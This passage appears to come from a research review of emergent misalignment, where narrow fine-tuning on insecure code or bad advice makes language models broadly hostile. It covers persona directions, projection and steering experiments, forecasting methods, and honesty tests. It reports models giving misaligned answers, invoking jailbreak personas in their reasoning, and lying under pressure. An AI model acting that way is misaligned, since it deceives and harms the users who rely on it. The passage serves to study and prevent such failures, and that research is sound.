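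To test whether the documents failed because they didn't look like answers, the researchers wrote a matching user request for each document and cleaned up the text while preserving its content and tone. Misalignment rates reached only 4.6%, in a model whose answers were incoherent 32% of the time. The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini use the documents only as inspiration for new requests and answers. Training on 1,000 of these pairs produced misalignment rates of up to 10.4% in Gemma 3, with fewer than 10% of answers incoherent. Pairs inspired by Gemma 3's documents also produced misalignment in Gemma 2.

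The subject matter contributed. After training at the same learning rate on pairs based on random documents, only 4.0% of Gemma 3's answers were misaligned. But putting human text into a request-and-answer format wasn't enough, so the structure of the answers or the phrasing of model-written text must also matter. The experiment doesn't separate the two.

Wang and colleagues had similar trouble when training on human-written code, mathematics and general answers. Some of their models gave misaligned answers but also gave incoherent ones. When the team stopped training before incoherence exceeded a low threshold, misalignment stayed below 1%, and the toxic persona feature was not very active. Human data may still cause emergent misalignment under other conditions. So far, the evidence for shared persona features comes overwhelmingly from model-written data and reinforcement learning.

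### How far different datasets move the same direction

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Anna Soligo and colleagues tested whether models trained on different bad advice end up with the same misalignment direction. For each misaligned model, they subtracted its mean activation on aligned answers from its mean activation on misaligned answers. Li, Dai and colleagues report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) that directions obtained this way from different models mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8. Wang and colleagues report that projecting one of these directions out of many other misaligned models made those models more aligned, and that adding it to an aligned model made that model misaligned.

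Behavioural evidence gives some support to this convergence. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice. On 168 prompts outside the training domains, their misalignment rates were 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3%. The study also measured how much training increased each model's preference for a fixed set of misaligned answers over aligned ones. Although the medical model had written all the answers, the average increase on ten validation pairs was almost identical in the three models, at 0.290, 0.296 and 0.290. Ten pairs is a small sample, and different internal changes could still produce similar preferences.

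Li and colleagues found that the convergence breaks down outside advice and general chat. They extracted misalignment directions from several fine-tuned versions of two open models and compared them across layers:

| Parent model | Training data compared | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|---:|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
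| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice rewritten as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences rewritten as code | −0.12 |

The comparison between medical advice and its rewritten version is the most informative because the similarity fell well below 0.8 even though the content stayed the same. Changing the format also reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5% across the models and datasets tested.

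Projecting out a misalignment direction from the wrong dataset can make a model more misaligned. In an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, projecting out its own misalignment direction lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while projecting out the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%. This is one model and one intervention layer, so the increase may not be typical. But it shows that a misalignment direction from one fine-tune does not always reduce misalignment in another fine-tune of the same parent. The advice datasets probably share a direction, and insecure code often seems to follow a different one.

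### The broad solution may be easier to learn

Domingues and colleagues say it is still contested why training on bad medical advice moves a direction that affects answers about politics or money. One proposed explanation concerns what is easiest for training to find.

A small LoRA addition trained on bad medical answers can fit them by pushing the model towards bad advice on every question. Restricting the push to medicine would also require it to detect medical questions. The training data contain no good answers to other questions, so training doesn't penalise the wider push. If the model already has a direction that produces bad advice, a small change in the weights can use it to fit many examples at once.

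In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), Soligo and colleagues argue for this kind of explanation and find that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task. Nadaf proposes that broad misalignment is easy to induce because the relevant persona subspace already exists before fine-tuning. He extracted that subspace before training any misaligned model, which avoids the circularity of finding a direction in a misaligned model and then presenting it as the cause.

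Wang and colleagues' reinforcement-learning results support the same conclusion. A dataset of wrong answers might teach a persona through thousands of details of wording, but their o3-mini model received only a score for each answer. Those scores provide very little information for building a malicious character, yet the model became broadly misaligned. This is easier to explain if training could draw on something the model had already learned.

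In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a narrow solution by varying the learning schedule on one narrow dataset. They found no strong run that fitted the training data equally well while staying better aligned on other questions. They also found that activation shifts overlapped moderately to highly between training and evaluation prompts. Both results are consistent with a broad solution being easy to learn, though varying the schedule can't rule out a narrow solution that the runs didn't reach.

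The easy solution may also depend on the training method. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) found that LoRA moved Qwen2.5 models along a persona direction, whereas full fine-tuning on insecure code moved the model the opposite way. Training on bad medical advice still had a broad effect. Most experiments on open models use LoRA, so they may overstate how consistently training moves models in one direction.

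### Training data as evidence about the speaker

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a reason why bad medical advice and hostility towards humans should share a direction, which the argument about ease doesn't explain. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text by many kinds of people and fictional characters, so it needs some representation of what each kind is likely to write. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. An example in which the Assistant writes insecure code is then evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is.

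Probability makes the idea more precise. If M is the hypothesis that the Assistant is malicious and C the hypothesis that it is competent and well-meaning, Bayes' rule gives:

odds of M over C after an example = odds before × P(answer | M) / P(answer | C)

Suppose the odds that the assistant is malicious start at 1 to 1,000, and a malicious assistant would be twice as likely as a benign one to write each insecure answer. Each example then doubles the odds, so they are about even after ten examples. In the educational control, the user asks for the insecure code, so a benign assistant is about as likely to write it as a malicious one, and the odds barely move.

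Persona selection also explains why the assistant feature falls as the toxic persona rises, since evidence for one character is evidence against another. It further predicts that training data that look harmless can affect honesty. Marks and colleagues consider training a model to keep its instructions confidential. They predict, but do not show experimentally, that training on answers that falsely deny knowing the instructions would make the Assistant more willing to lie in general, while training on answers that openly decline to reveal them should not.

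Some of the best evidence for persona selection comes from models' written reasoning, which can be read without interpreting a feature. When Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini for wrong advice, its reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona or to characters from well-known jailbreaks. The original model had often referred to itself as ChatGPT. Models rewarded for correct advice mentioned alternative personas much less often.

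The formula isn't a literal description of fine-tuning, which adjusts weights by gradient descent and doesn't calculate odds. Marks and colleagues think the evidence is too weak to support a strict version of persona selection, in which fine-tuning only updates a distribution over characters. They also warn that researchers may find representations inherited from pretraining easier to interpret than new ones, which would make persona selection look better supported than it is.

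Another weakness is that the theory can accommodate many outcomes. Someone who writes insecure code might be malicious, careless or joking, and the theory doesn't specify in advance how much weight each character should get. Vetter and colleagues also failed to misalign models with villainous human writing, which is hard to explain if any suitable answer counts as evidence about the Assistant. They suggest that model-written answers are better at attaching an existing persona to the assistant role, but they haven't tested this directly.

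### Distance from the training data

Li and colleagues explain emergent misalignment as ordinary generalisation from the training data and reject the idea of a general evil persona. They trained six open models on four harmful datasets, in 12 combinations, and scored the models' answers to 822 prompts from 0 to 100 for evilness. Before training, they had measured the cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity) between each prompt's activation and the average activation on the training prompts.

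Prompts closer to the training data led to more evil answers. The rank correlation between distance from the training data and evil averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the same models before training. This fits earlier results on conditional misalignment, in which models trained on insecure code behaved worse when prompts evoked coding.

The correlation explains less about individual answers than it appears to. The researchers averaged the scores within groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the variation. They also reported the layer with the best result, although many other layers showed the same trend. For the three advice datasets, prompts near the training data also tended to be more open-ended, which leaves more room for an evil answer. That confound didn't appear for insecure code.

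Distance also failed to predict how evil an answer would be when the meaning of the prompt hardly changed. Adding random tokens to the end of a question could greatly change the evilness of the answer, but the correlation between distance and evilness was only −0.12 to −0.06 across three models. A direction fitted to the misaligned models' own scores had a higher correlation, at 0.53 to 0.75. Fitting it requires a model that is already misaligned, so it explains variation between prompts after training but can't replace a forecast made beforehand.

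They argue against the persona explanation mainly by comparing fine-tuned models with models prompted to be evil. In four models fine-tuned on insecure code, evilness fell with distance from the training data, with an average correlation of −0.75. The average correlation was −0.08 with an evil system prompt and +0.43 with eight examples of evil answers. If fine-tuning switched the model to the same general persona as the prompt, these patterns should be more alike.

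This is good evidence against a complete switch but weaker evidence against a partial one, because training could make a persona more accessible while the prompt determines how strongly it appears. The average for the evil system prompt also combines very different results across models, from −0.66 in Olmo to +0.69 in Gemma. Persona selection is compatible with dependence on the fine-tuning data if those data determine where a persona appears and pretraining determines what it is like. Li and colleagues do rule out treating the persona as a single setting that rises equally for every prompt.

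### Losing the ability to keep personas apart

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful training also damages the mechanisms a model uses to represent different characters. They asked four models to answer a questionnaire about morality in the voices of 100 personas, repeating each question ten times. After training on insecure code, the models gave answers closer to the ends of the scale. GPT-4o chose the lowest or highest rating 19% of the time before training, 73% after training on insecure code, and 48% after training on secure code.

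The models also became less consistent when they answered the same question in the same role. Measured consistency fell by an average of 75% after training on insecure code and by 60% after training on secure code, so most of the loss seems to be a side effect of fine-tuning in general. The remaining difference is unlikely to come from a broad loss of ability, because accuracy on a general knowledge test didn't fall detectably.

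To look for a matching change inside a model, they gave Qwen3-235B 1,000 personas and measured how many directions the resulting activations varied along. They used the participation ratio:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance along one independent axis. Two axes with equal variance give a ratio of 2, while variances of 3 and 1 give 16/10, or 1.6, because most of the variation lies along one axis. At the final layer, the insecure-code model's ratio was 10.5% below the original model's, and about 7 percentage points of that drop remained after subtracting the change in the secure-code model. Averaged over all 94 layers, the two fine-tuned models differed by only half a percentage point. Each fine-tuned model came from only one training run.

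"Collapse" seems too strong a word for these results. After insecure-code training, the average answers of different personas moved further apart, by 70% on average, which one would not expect if the model could no longer distinguish the personas. Costa and Vicente interpret the increase as cruder, more all-or-nothing role-play. Another of their findings challenges persona selection more directly. Most of the misaligned models still gave high ratings to care and fairness, while the original models gave low ratings when told to play a toxic character, so a simple switch to that character doesn't explain the misaligned models' ratings.

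Costa and Vicente accept that a model could shift towards a darker persona and lose some of its ability to represent others at the same time. If every persona moved equally far along a persona vector, the average projection on that vector would change but the participation ratio would stay the same. The average projection could miss a loss of ability to represent other personas, because the personas could bunch into fewer directions around the same average, which would lower only the participation ratio.

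## Whether the directions cause the broad change

A model can shift along a direction during fine-tuning without that shift causing broad misalignment, so researchers have to intervene on the direction to show that it is a cause. Misalignment should fall when they remove the direction and rise when they add it to a model that never had the bad training, while a random direction should have neither effect. The steering experiments on GPT-4o's toxic persona feature met much of this standard. But Wang and colleagues found that feature by comparing misaligned models with the model they were fine-tuned from, so it might be a result of training rather than something that training used.

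Two studies from July 2026 go further. Nadaf used the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and fixed his directions before training any model. Drake and Eberstadt used the 32-billion-parameter version and varied the fine-tuning method while keeping the data the same. Neither study measured dishonesty separately, so the results apply to broad misalignment as the usual judge scores it.

### Reading a subspace from identical text

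Nadaf kept differences in wording out of his directions by having Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct generate one answer to each question under a neutral system prompt. He then ran the model on that answer twice, once with a system prompt describing the speaker as a writer who gives dangerously reckless and harmful guidance, and once with a prompt describing a careful and helpful writer. The answer's tokens were identical both times, so any difference in their activations came from the description of the speaker.

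He used 12 questions each on medicine, finance, sports and code. For each question and each of 24 middle layers, he subtracted the average activation under the careful description from the average under the reckless one, which gave 288 difference vectors per domain. He then found the four perpendicular directions that capture as much of these differences as possible. These directions span a subspace, the set of all points one can reach by moving along them.

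To compare the subspaces of two domains, he calculated:

overlap = (cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + cos²θ₃ + cos²θ₄) / 4

Each θ is the angle between a direction in one subspace and its best match in the other. The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two random four-dimensional subspaces of a 5,120-dimensional space have an average overlap of 4/5,120, or 0.00078. The four persona subspaces had an average overlap of 0.513, and the least similar pair, medicine and code, had an overlap of 0.479.

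This result is less remarkable than the comparison with chance suggests. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, so the differences between almost any two sets of prompts will overlap more than random subspaces do. Nadaf repeated the procedure with descriptions that differed in writing style or in topic, and found overlaps of 0.801 for style and 0.455 for topic. The topic overlap is a more useful benchmark than the chance level of 0.00078, and the persona overlap is only modestly above it.

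The persona subspace is at least mostly distinct from style. When the four domains were combined into one shared subspace for persona and another for style, the two overlapped by only 0.182. But none of this geometry shows that the persona subspace affects what the model writes.

### Removing the subspace and adding it

Nadaf next fine-tuned the model with LoRA on risky financial advice while projecting the subspace out of its activations. At layers 18, 24 and 30 he replaced each activation h with:

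h − (h·q₁)q₁ − (h·q₂)q₂ − (h·q₃)q₃ − (h·q₄)q₄

The q's are mutually perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace at that layer. The result has no component along any of them, so the layers above receive no information along those directions, and the training signal can't pass back along them to the layers below. Nadaf switched the projection off before testing, so the test measured what the model had learned without the subspace.

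Ordinary fine-tuning made 27.7% of answers misaligned on a test with 83 groups of questions. Projecting out the subspace during training reduced the rate to 0.0%, while projecting out a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. The model trained without the subspace also gave more coherent answers than the ordinary fine-tune, scoring 96 out of 100 against 86, so the projection hadn't simply broken the model. The result held for training on reckless sports advice and after a second pass through the data.

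The subspace overlaps with a direction for the model's default assistant persona (cosine similarity 0.565), so projecting out the subspace might have changed how the model behaves as an assistant. Nadaf removed the overlap from the subspace and repeated the experiment, and misalignment was still 0.0%.

However, the random control is weaker than it looks, because a random subspace captures very little of a typical activation and removing it changes almost nothing. The persona subspace captures much more. A better control would be an unrelated subspace that captures as much as the persona subspace does. Nadaf didn't run that control, and he drew only one random subspace.

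For the opposite test, he added the subspace's leading direction to the activations of the original model, without any fine-tuning. He set the size of the addition as a share of the typical activation length at each layer:

| Size of the addition | Misaligned answers |
|---:|---:|
| 10% | 0.0% |
| 15% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 5.6% |
| 25% | 19.8% |
| 30% | 45.4% |

At least 98% of answers stayed coherent over this range, and a random direction of the same length produced no misaligned answers. So a direction taken from the model before fine-tuning can make that model more misaligned than fine-tuning on bad advice does. Above this range the answers become incoherent, and at 50% fewer than one in twenty was coherent.

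Removing the subspace after training works less well. Nadaf took a published model that was already misaligned and projected the subspace out while the model generated its answers. Misalignment fell from 27.9% to 17.7%, while projecting out a random subspace left it at 28.2%. The trained model may have other ways of expressing the misalignment, or projection may be a weaker intervention at that stage, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

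He also tried removing the subspace from the weight gradient, the signal that determines how each training step changes the weights. This stops the matrices that write into the activations from changing along the subspace, but leaves the activations themselves alone. It had no effect, with 26.6% of answers misaligned against 26.7% without the filter. (These runs trained fewer kinds of matrix than the main experiment, so each needs comparing with its own control.)

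In three published misaligned models, only 0.3% of the weight change lay along the persona subspace, and subtracting that part did not reduce misalignment. The rest of the weight change can still affect the persona direction, because an early layer can write something outside the subspace that a later layer turns into movement inside it. An auditor who searched a model's weights for the persona direction could therefore miss most of what training had done.

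### The narrow behaviour disappears too

The main objection to the 0.0% result is that the protected model also failed to learn what the data taught. The ordinary fine-tuned model gave reckless financial advice in 90.2% of scored answers to finance questions, and the protected model never did. Before running the experiment, Nadaf had set a limit of five percentage points on the drop in this behaviour. If the projection stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, it is less surprising that the model showed no broad change.

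This measurement also has a problem, because the judge scored the narrow behaviour on the same alignment scale as broad misalignment. Anything that makes all answers more benign will therefore drive both to zero. Reckless financial advice might also be one expression of the disposition that the subspace carries, in which case the two could not be separated. Or the projection might prevent the model from representing bad characters of any kind. Nadaf didn't test whether the protected model could still play a villain on request, which would be needed to rule this out.

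A related experiment suggests that the third possibility is real. Nadaf prevented fine-tuning from changing the weights along directions shared by three misaligned models. This slightly reduced the model's tendency to give misaligned answers, but it also weakened its preference for in-character text when it was asked to portray a capable bad author. Measured in log-probabilities, that preference fell from 9.3 to 3.5, whereas with an equivalent random constraint it was 9.6.

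Other researchers have managed to reduce the broad effect while keeping most of the narrow one. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, first used steering to find sparse-autoencoder features that controlled misalignment in Llama-3.1-8B, much as Wang and colleagues had done with GPT-4o. They then fine-tuned the original model with an extra penalty for each feature that promotes misalignment:

penalty = λ × max(0, strength now − strength in the original model)²

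The constant λ sets the penalty's weight. The penalty is zero unless training strengthens the feature, so the model can still change in other ways. A mirrored version penalizes the weakening of features when that weakening is associated with misalignment. Averaged over six kinds of bad training data, broad misalignment fell by 93%, while performance on the narrow task of giving wrong answers fell by only about 4%. The features came from a model trained on bad financial advice, but blocking them also reduced misalignment when the bad training data covered other subjects.

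This is good evidence that the broad change can be separated from the narrow one. But it doesn't show what Nadaf's projection removed, because the model, features and intervention were all different. The penalty also stopped working with longer training. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found signs that the model had shifted to other features or layers with a similar function. Nadaf's strict projection still held misalignment at 0.02% after two passes through the data.

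Concept-ablation fine-tuning, which Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, is closer to Nadaf's method. It also projects directions out during training, but it finds them by comparing a model with a misaligned fine-tuned version. People then read text that activates each candidate direction and choose the ones that look undesirable. According to Drake and Eberstadt, the method reduced misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in a coding version of Qwen2.5-32B. Nadaf reports that removing the leading candidates without this human selection also destroyed performance on the intended task.

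Drake and Eberstadt projected out a single persona direction while training the general Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with LoRA. In three runs, between 0.8% and 1.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.4% to 6.0% when they projected out a random direction. In the run for which they report both figures, the share of insecure code was 8.0% with the persona direction removed and 10.4% with the random one removed. Because the model mostly kept the narrow skill, this result supports a causal role for the persona direction better than Nadaf's more dramatic result does. Some misalignment remained, so the direction doesn't account for all of it.

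### What the first training step predicts

If the relevant structure exists before fine-tuning, the first update to the weights might already show where training will lead. Nadaf tested this using pairs of answers to questions unrelated to the training data. For each pair he calculated a margin:

M = log P(misaligned answer) − log P(aligned answer)

The margin rises when the misaligned answer becomes more probable relative to the aligned one. Adam, the standard algorithm he used for training, changes almost every weight by the same amount in its first step. Only the sign of each weight's gradient matters, so the direction of the first step is:

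u = −sign(∇L)

Here L is the loss on the training data and ∇L lists how much it rises as each weight increases. The effect of the step on the margin is then, to a first approximation, proportional to:

R = ∇M · u

A positive R means the step pushes the model towards the misaligned answer. Nadaf calculated R for 75 groups of questions, then fine-tuned the model on insecure code and on the educational control. The correlation between R and the later change in the margin was between 0.77 and 0.80. It was already that high after 20 steps and hardly changed by the end of training at step 375.

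That correlation is strong, but R mostly forecasts which questions will move, not which dataset will cause misalignment. Both datasets raised the average margin by similar amounts, and R calculated from one dataset predicted movement under the other nearly as well as under its own. Insecure code pushed the margin up more than the educational version in 69% of the groups, but the difference was only about 7% of their shared push, and the judge's scores for free answers showed no difference.

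R works less well for comparing unrelated datasets. The first training step on ordinary, helpful chat pushed the model towards the misaligned answers more than the first step on insecure code did, and insecure code with its requests and answers shuffled pushed it further still. A developer who ranked datasets by R would have rated the harmless chat as more dangerous than the insecure code.

Log-probabilities are an unreliable substitute for behaviour. In another experiment, Nadaf trained separately on a mixture of bad data from four domains and on a harmless mixture of the same size. The bad mixture raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 128 and the harmless one by 115. Yet the judge found 26.9% of answers misaligned after the bad mixture and 1.0% after the harmless one.

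R also gives no direct information about the persona subspace, which doesn't appear in the formula. The first step seems a poor guide to the whole course of training. Nadaf found that the total weight changes of three models that were actually misaligned pointed towards a higher margin five to seven times less strongly than the first step on insecure code did.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same data

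All of Nadaf's results come from LoRA. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, using the same examples, prompt format and number of steps. They counted misaligned answers as a share of all answers, including incoherent ones, which gives somewhat lower rates than the usual method. For the chat version of the model, the results were:

| Training data | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
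|---|---:|---:|
| Insecure code | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| Secure code | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Bad medical advice | 25.1% | 22.1% |
| Good medical advice | 0.3% | 1.0% |

The code figures combine four training runs for each cell, and the medical figures come from one. LoRA on insecure code produced clear misalignment in four of five total runs, so the outcome can vary even when the data and method are fixed. The difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning remained when both used the same training script, learning rate and type of chip.

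Full fine-tuning seems to cause less misalignment than LoRA here, but the ratio of 3.4 to 0.3 exaggerates the difference, because much of the gap comes from the kind of answer the models give. In one full fine-tuning run, 702 of 800 answers to ordinary questions were code, which the judge can't assess for hostility in the same way as prose. Only 87 were coherent prose, and one of those was misaligned (about 1%). In a matching LoRA run, 6% of coherent prose answers were misaligned. A gentler version of full fine-tuning produced 429 coherent prose answers, of which 7 (1.6%) were misaligned.

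LoRA and full fine-tuning also moved the activations differently. Drake and Eberstadt calculated a misalignment direction from models they had trained with LoRA, using Soligo and colleagues' method. They then measured the cosine similarity between this direction and the activation shift on a fixed set of texts, which was +0.11 after LoRA and −0.10 after full fine-tuning.

The first comparison used the same answers that had defined the direction. On 200 ordinary answers from the original chat model, the similarities were −0.04 for LoRA and −0.21 for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning had the lower similarity on both sets of answers, but LoRA moved the chat model towards the direction only on the first set. Full fine-tuning on secure code also moved the model away from the direction, so the security holes don't explain that movement.

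The researchers attribute the difference to capacity. A small LoRA addition has limited room to build a new mechanism for writing insecure code, so it uses a persona that already tends to produce such code. Full fine-tuning can build the new mechanism, so it doesn't need the persona. Consistent with this, misaligned answers fell from 10.4% to 1.3% as they raised the LoRA rank from 1 to 64. Bad medical advice may be so close to general misbehaviour that learning it produces the broad change with either method.

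Other results are harder to explain by capacity. Full fine-tuning ended with a higher training loss than LoRA, even though it has more room to fit the data. At a lower learning rate the effect of rank reversed, with the rank-1 addition learning nothing and the rank-64 one producing 5.1% misaligned answers. Rank made little difference in the 7B and 14B models, where misalignment stayed at about 2% or less. "Capacity" therefore seems to cover several things, including how far training has gone, and Drake and Eberstadt treat rank and learning rate as a combined dose.

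### Moving a direction between models

A direction taken from a misaligned model might work only in that model. Drake and Eberstadt tested this by moving directions between the chat version of Qwen2.5-32B and the base version, which has had pretraining but no chat training. They added a direction from a misaligned fine-tune of the chat version to the activations of the base model without fine-tuning. They also added a direction from a misaligned fine-tune of the base model to a chat model trained on secure code.

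Across three sets of training runs, 2.8% of answers were misaligned with the transplants, compared with about 1.1% with random directions. The misaligned answers from the transplants were spread over all eight test questions. On 20 questions not used to define the direction, the base model gave 6.3% misaligned answers with the transplant, 3.4% with a random direction and 3.8% with no intervention. The effect is small, but the recipient had never seen the harmful data, so its own training can't explain it.

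The same direction produced no misaligned answers in 800 from the original chat model. But when Drake and Eberstadt used the standard recipe to build an "evil" persona vector from that model and added it, 11.5% of the answers were misaligned. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.35 to 0.55, and both could cause misalignment in some models.

In a model misaligned by full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, projecting out the model's own misalignment direction while it answered cut the rate of misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%. Projecting out a random direction had no such effect. Projecting out the evil persona vector didn't reduce the rate either, which was 27.3% with the projection and 21.0% without it. The test is imperfect because the researchers applied the projection at the network's final layers, where it may work differently.

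This matters for forecasting because, before training, a developer can extract directions only from the original model. The evil persona vector was available then and could cause misalignment, but this training run doesn't seem to have relied on it. Nadaf's subspace was also available before training, and it did prevent misalignment. His method might have succeeded because it held the wording constant or because it kept four directions at each of three layers, but nobody has compared the two in the same model.

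Drake and Eberstadt also found that the misaligned models don't all share one direction. They compared directions from four datasets after whitening, which rescales the activation space so that directions with large natural variation don't dominate the comparison. The similarity between insecure code and bad medical advice was 0.27, and the other five pairs were between 0.03 and 0.12. Whitening reduced the similarity between risky financial advice and extreme sports from 0.57 to 0.04. Some of the convergence that earlier studies reported may therefore reflect the general shape of activation space. The low similarities also fit Li and colleagues' finding that removing the wrong dataset's direction can make a model worse.

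### Projecting out and steering away

Projecting a direction out during training and steering away from it can have opposite effects. Drake and Eberstadt subtracted a fixed multiple of the misalignment direction from the activations during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, and stopped subtracting it before the test. Misaligned answers rose from about 19% to 28% in the 32B model and from 24% to 50% in the 7B model. Subtracting random directions of the same length left the rate at or below its usual level, and each pattern held in all three training runs.

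In a simplified example, the original model's average projection on the direction is 2, and the training answers are easiest to produce when that projection is 6. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights so that the projection rises by 4.

If researchers subtract 5 throughout training, the weights have to produce a projection of 11 for the model to end up at 6. When the researchers stop subtracting, the projection stays at 11, which is further along the direction than ordinary training would have taken the model. Projecting out the direction instead makes the projection zero at that point, whatever the weights do. Changes along the direction then can't lower the loss, so the projection should return to near 2 when the intervention is removed.

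The same logic explains why preventative steering, which adds an unwanted direction during training, can protect a model. Suppose the original model's projection is 2 and the training data calls for 6. If researchers add 5, the projection starts at 7, and the weights only need to lower it by 1. The protection is partial. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) found that models still often showed the sycophancy or hallucination in their training data, and that the technique also changed how readily they complied with harmful requests.

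Drake and Eberstadt offer compensation of this kind as an interpretation. They also suggest that the effect of removing a direction depends on the dataset. Removal would help when the persona is a shortcut, as with insecure code, but could backfire when the persona is part of a larger solution, as with bad medical advice. Nadaf's results count against the second half of that idea. His training data were openly bad financial and sports advice, yet projecting the subspace out during training completely prevented misalignment. The choice between projecting and steering therefore seems to matter more than the choice of dataset.

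The comparison is still confounded because Nadaf used LoRA on a smaller model. Projecting out a direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice would answer the question more directly. Drake and Eberstadt saw misalignment fall when they projected out a direction in a model trained this way, but they did so only after training.

They also steered towards the misalignment direction during full fine-tuning on insecure code and got 0.5% misaligned answers, the same as without steering. They conclude that pushing a model along the direction isn't enough to make training cause the broad change. But if the compensation explanation is right, steering towards a trait during training removes the pressure to learn it, so we would expect no increase whether or not their conclusion is true.

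### The loss test

If fine-tuning shifts a model towards a persona because the persona helps it fit the data, the training loss should fall as the model moves along the persona's direction. Drake and Eberstadt measured the slope of the loss along their misalignment direction before and after training. In the original 32B chat model, the slope was −0.52 on insecure code, −0.37 on secure code and about zero for a random direction. Moving the model along the misalignment direction therefore makes insecure code more probable, but it has a similar effect on secure code, even though training on secure code caused almost no misalignment.

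They then measured the slope in models that had finished full fine-tuning on four datasets. Here the size of the slope shows how much the trained model depends on the direction to produce its training answers. A separate rating recorded how openly harmful each dataset's answers were.

| Training data | Openly harmful (0–100) | Size of loss slope | Misaligned answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Insecure code | 38 | 0.004 | 0.1% |
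| Extreme sports advice | 66 | 0.106 | 6.4% |
| Risky financial advice | 53 | 0.130 | 13.9% |
| Bad medical advice | 48 | 0.150 | 21.7% |

Unlike the harmfulness rating, the slope correctly ranks the datasets by how much misalignment they caused. A developer who screened training data only for openly harmful content would have worried most about the sports advice, which caused less than a third as much misalignment as the medical advice.

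With four datasets, a measure unrelated to misalignment would rank them correctly by chance one time in 24. Each slope also comes from a single training run. In the 7B model, the slope after training on bad medical advice was only 0.013, although 24% of the model's answers were misaligned, so a threshold chosen on one model could fail badly on another.

The ranking uses models that have already been fine-tuned, which is a larger problem for a forecaster. By then it is easier to ask the models questions and have a judge score the answers. The version of the test that uses only the original model could serve as a forecast, but Drake and Eberstadt report it at 32B only for the two code datasets, and the gap between those was modest.

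Changing the prompts can remove the advantage of using the persona. In a technique called inoculation, Drake and Eberstadt added a statement to the insecure-code data presenting the task as a legitimate security exercise that the user had asked for. In three LoRA runs, misaligned answers to the standard questions fell from about 5% to zero, although the training answers still contained the same insecure code. The educational control in the original experiment relied on the same idea, and some of its misalignment reappeared when questions resembled the training prompts, so a model that scores zero on the standard questions may still be misaligned.

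### Forecasts and the training method

A forecast based only on the training data and the original model is the same whether a developer plans to use LoRA or full fine-tuning. For Drake and Eberstadt's 32B model, the forecast for insecure code would be the same for both methods and every LoRA rank, although the misalignment rates differed severalfold. It would also miss the effect of any steering during training. A better direction cannot fix this, because the forecast doesn't account for how the model will be trained.

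Such a forecast could still be useful for ranking datasets that will go through the same training. Bad medical advice caused far more misalignment than insecure code under both methods, so a measure that put them in that order would have been right for both. Predicting how often a dataset will produce misalignment is harder, and would require test runs with the intended method, LoRA rank, learning rate and model. LoRA is the obvious choice for those tests because it takes less compute, but a developer who then trains all the weights could get quite a different result.

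## Whether narrow training makes models dishonest

Most studies of emergent misalignment, including the experiments on Qwen2.5 above, measure how harmful or hostile a model's answers are. A judge scoring harm can't distinguish a lie from an honest mistake, so these studies leave open whether narrow training makes models dishonest. Testing for dishonesty requires comparing a model's statements with its beliefs.

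### How the tests detect a lie

*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports two such tests on fine-tuned models. One was Ren and colleagues' MASK benchmark, which counts an answer under pressure as a lie if it contradicts the model's answers to neutral questions. In one example, the model has information that a product is under investigation for harmful substances but tells a customer that it is healthy. The honesty score is the percentage of cases without a lie.

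Hu and colleagues used three of MASK's six kinds of situation. In "provided facts", the prompt contains the true facts. In "disinformation", it calls for misleading text, and in "statistics", it pushes the model to misstate a figure. The provided-facts cases give the clearest evidence of lying, because a false answer is unlikely to come from ignorance when the facts are in the prompt.

Researchers ask the neutral questions after fine-tuning, so MASK uses the model's beliefs at that point. If training on false answers has changed a belief, repeating the new belief doesn't count as a lie. But MASK can also miss a model that lies about a fact every time, because a model passes as honest if it gives the same false answer to neutral questions and under pressure.

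The other test, DeceptionBench, has the model write out its reasoning before its answer. It counts a response as deceptive if the reasoning agrees with the model's belief but the final answer contradicts it. However, the questions cover more than factual claims. In another of Hu and colleagues' examples, the model reasons that a misleading advertising campaign would be unethical, then recommends it anyway in its final answer. A model can recommend something against its own judgement without asserting a falsehood, so MASK comes closer to measuring lies.

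### Training on wrong answers

Hu and colleagues fine-tuned three open models with rank-32 LoRA on datasets that Runjin Chen and colleagues had published. Each dataset comes in three versions, with correct, subtly wrong or severely wrong answers. After training on finance and law, the honesty scores on provided facts were:

| Model | Domain | Before training | Correct answers | Subtly wrong | Severely wrong |
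|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Finance | 47.8 | 49.3 | 21.2 | 15.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Law | 47.8 | 52.6 | 20.1 | 11.7 |
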